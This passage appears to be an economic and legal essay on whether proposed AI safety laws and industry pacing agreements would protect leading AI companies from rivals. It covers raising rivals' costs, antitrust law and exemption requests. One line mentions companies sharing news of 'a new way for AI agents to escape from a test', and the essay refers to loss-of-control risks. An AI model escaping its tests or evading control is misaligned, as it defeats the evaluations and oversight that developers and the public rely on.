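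Altman takes a middle position. He told Politico that society should accept some cyberattacks, fraud and misuse in exchange for open access to AI, but not catastrophic risks such as a complete loss of control (Ekonomist's *OpenAI CEO’su Sam Altman*).

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can try to drive out competitors by selling below cost, but a large firm then loses money on many sales. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the American economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that it may do better to raise its competitors' costs. Competitors with higher costs immediately sell less, even if they stay open. The firm can profit even if its own costs rise too, as long as it gains more from extra sales or higher prices. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining, which raised costs most for mines that relied more on labour.

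Suppose a large AI company has sales of 1,000 and a profit of 200, while a small one has sales of 60 and a profit of 12. A new law makes every AI company spend 20 a year on testing, security and lawyers. The small company would lose 8 a year, so it closes. If the large company takes over 50 of its sales, and each unit of extra sales adds 0.6 to profit, it earns another 30. After paying the 20, its profit is 210, which is 10 more than before the law.

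| Rule | Large company's profit | Small company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 | 12 |
| Every company spends 20 | 210 | 0 (closed) |
| Every company spends 2 per cent of sales | 180 | 10.8 |
| Only the large company spends 20 | 180 | 12 |

The large company profits from the rule in the second row even if it has no ill will. If it took over only 30 of the small company's sales, it would lose 2, but it would still support the rule if its w exceeded 1/6, because it would count w times the small company's loss of 12 as a gain. Under the last two rules, the small company survives and the large one pays, so a spoiler would have little reason to ask for them.

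People with better motives may support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named after the supporters of American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not need to meet, and politicians could take the bootleggers' support while giving the Baptists' reasons. A law on AI safety could likewise attract researchers who fear a disaster and companies that want less competition.

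*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the partisan newsletter Malone News, offers the American meat inspection law of 1906 as a precedent. The large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891, when it helped them regain access to European markets. In 1906 they fought over who would pay for it, and the Treasury went on paying for the inspectors. The newsletter cites the economist Patrick Newman, who concluded that the law extended the large packers' compliance requirements to their smaller competitors. The large packers clearly gained from inspection, but this doesn't show that the public would have been better off without it.

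### Would AI safety laws protect the leaders?

Critics of Amodei's plan fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests. Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 warnings by Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

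Smaller developers make the same complaint. In Public Radio East's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models says the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power, capital and customers.

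Anthropic replies that its rules would cover only the most advanced models. Amodei says they would slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors.

Who is right depends on the kind of limit. If every developer has to stop, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If every developer has to slow to half speed, the same gap in capability takes a year to cross. But if the law sets a ceiling at the leaders' present level and doesn't restrict anyone below it, his institute can reach that level in six months while the leaders wait. The waiting period also falls mainly on the leaders if it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

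A ceiling still stops a newcomer from overtaking the leaders, who keep their customers and computing power. Compliance costs are probably a smaller obstacle at the frontier, where developers already spend billions on training. They matter more to a company with a modest model if a badly drafted law happens to cover it.

Amodei can also say that his limits would bind Anthropic heavily. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its own systems. A ban on using the newest model for research would therefore probably slow Anthropic more than a company that automates less. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, which would fit a company that would accept a longer one if its rivals had to as well, but also one that expects Congress never to pass the law.

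Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts Amodei's essay. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

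Bullock objects to a law that would be too weak to restrain the companies that wrote it, while Frosst and Bellamy worry that such companies could write laws that hold back their rivals. Either kind of law would serve the leading companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a framework proposed by OpenAI. A government body called CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff.

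*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Lobbying may explain this, but legislators also find it easier to require what companies have shown they can do.

### Why a pact to slow down can look like a cartel

Companies could try to agree on limits among themselves while they wait for Congress, but competition law would be an obstacle. The adviser Recep Gündüz, in *İnsanlık namına yavaşlıyormuş gibi yapmak*, explains that competition benefits consumers by putting pressure on companies not to slow down. A promise to slow down together removes that pressure. He also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that any company may slow down alone without asking permission. That is true, but it does not help a company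 that would hold back only if its rivals did.

The main American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, like a deal among oil companies to pump less. If a restriction has no purpose except to limit competition, courts call it "naked" and condemn it without considering its benefits. If it supports a legitimate joint project, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

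A good motive is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a naked restraint on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a joint promise to slow development very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

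Lawyers disagree about how AI agreements would fare under competition law. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own problem by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, presumably because a catastrophe would destroy much of it.

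A lawsuit filed on 18 September may test these arguments. Four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Much of their evidence is public statements, including the other companies' quick endorsements of Amodei's September essay. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made one, and praise for the same essay does not by itself prove that.

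American courts generally protect companies from antitrust claims when they petition the government together, even if they hope to damage competitors. A company that wants to hold back its rivals would therefore usually be safe if it persuaded Congress to burden them, while honest companies that privately agreed to slow down could be sued for three times the damage.

### The research exemption and the advice of autumn 2026

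The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together. Courts must judge a joint research project under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government within 90 days of agreeing to the project, anyone who successfully sues over it can recover only the actual damage instead of three times as much.

The Act would suit AI companies that jointly studied how to detect deception in their models. But it generally does not cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research, as a pact to slow down would. Companies can still be sued even over research it does cover. Holland & Knight calls the Act's protection partial and recommends involving the government.

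There was also little official guidance. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that Amodei used a September essay to ask for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Koenig's title quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who was suspicious of companies that wanted regulation and an exemption at the same time.

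Other officials thought safety work did not need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter said the law did not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security.

The same article advises companies to define a joint project narrowly, exchange as little commercially sensitive information as possible, keep making their own decisions and consider whether the project would exclude anyone. It suggests a 2014 government statement on sharing information about cyberattacks as a model. Companies could tell each other about a new way for AI agents to escape from a test, for example, but the statement does not settle whether they may agree on release dates or capability limits. Companies can ask the Justice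 Department to review a plan in advance, although its approval would not stop customers from suing.

Altman said in September that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin safety work. OpenAI was already writing safety cases before starting major reinforcement-learning runs, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*).

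Altman is right about most safety work, which a company can do alone or with carefully limited cooperation. Amodei was asking about a joint limit on speed, which is harder, and Altman's statement does not show that such a limit would be legal. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, but it would not settle whether a joint limit on speed is legal. Bloomberg's source said lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill.

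### Telling restraint from exclusion

Courts and legislators can examine the rule a company proposes, though they cannot observe the company's rivalry weight, w. Suppose a rule makes nobody safer and imposes a burden of a on its author and b on its only rival. A spoiler values that rule at wb − a. If the burdens are equal, this value is negative for every w below 1, so the spoiler would not propose the rule. If the burden is 4 for the author and 10 for the rival, a spoiler with w above 0.4 would want the rule. It therefore helps to ask whether a rule binds its author as tightly as everyone else.

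A rule that sets equal burdens may have unequal effects if nobody can check compliance. If both companies face a burden of 10 but the author expects to evade half of its own, the useless rule becomes attractive to an author with a w above 0.5. Evaluators with ties to the author may not remove doubts about its compliance. The American Conservative objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties do not show that either evaluator would hide a breach.

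A limit can become useless once the danger passes, but a spoiler that it burdens less than its rivals will want to keep it. The law should therefore specify the conditions for ending the limit. A fixed expiry date would encourage companies to prepare to race as it approached, so it is better to relax the limit when safeguards reach an agreed standard, as judged by someone who does not profit from the limit.

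Newcomers also have to be able to meet the rule. In the earlier example, an equal payment of 20 closed the small company and enriched the large one. A payment that rises with sales, or a limit that applies only at the frontier, avoids this. Newcomers also need a published standard that they can meet without the consent of existing companies. Amodei's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would set a threshold based on computing power, restrict the government's blocking power to four named risks, and protect against political favouritism. Those limits would make it harder to use the law against a chosen competitor.

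The waiting period does fairly well by these standards. It would bind Anthropic, evaluators inside each company could check compliance, and smaller developers could ignore it until they reached the frontier. The law would still need to specify when the waiting period ends. An industry-wide freeze does worse, because it would hold newcomers where they are even if their models were harmless. The October draft, as Bullock describes it, would barely have restricted those who wrote it.

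These questions can help identify a rule that holds back rivals, but not one that lets all the companies neglect the public. The European Commission fined several carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. The carmakers had all accepted the same limit and shut nobody out. An AI agreement could do similar damage if its members promised not to exceed a common safety standard, so any shared standard should be a minimum that each company is free to exceed.
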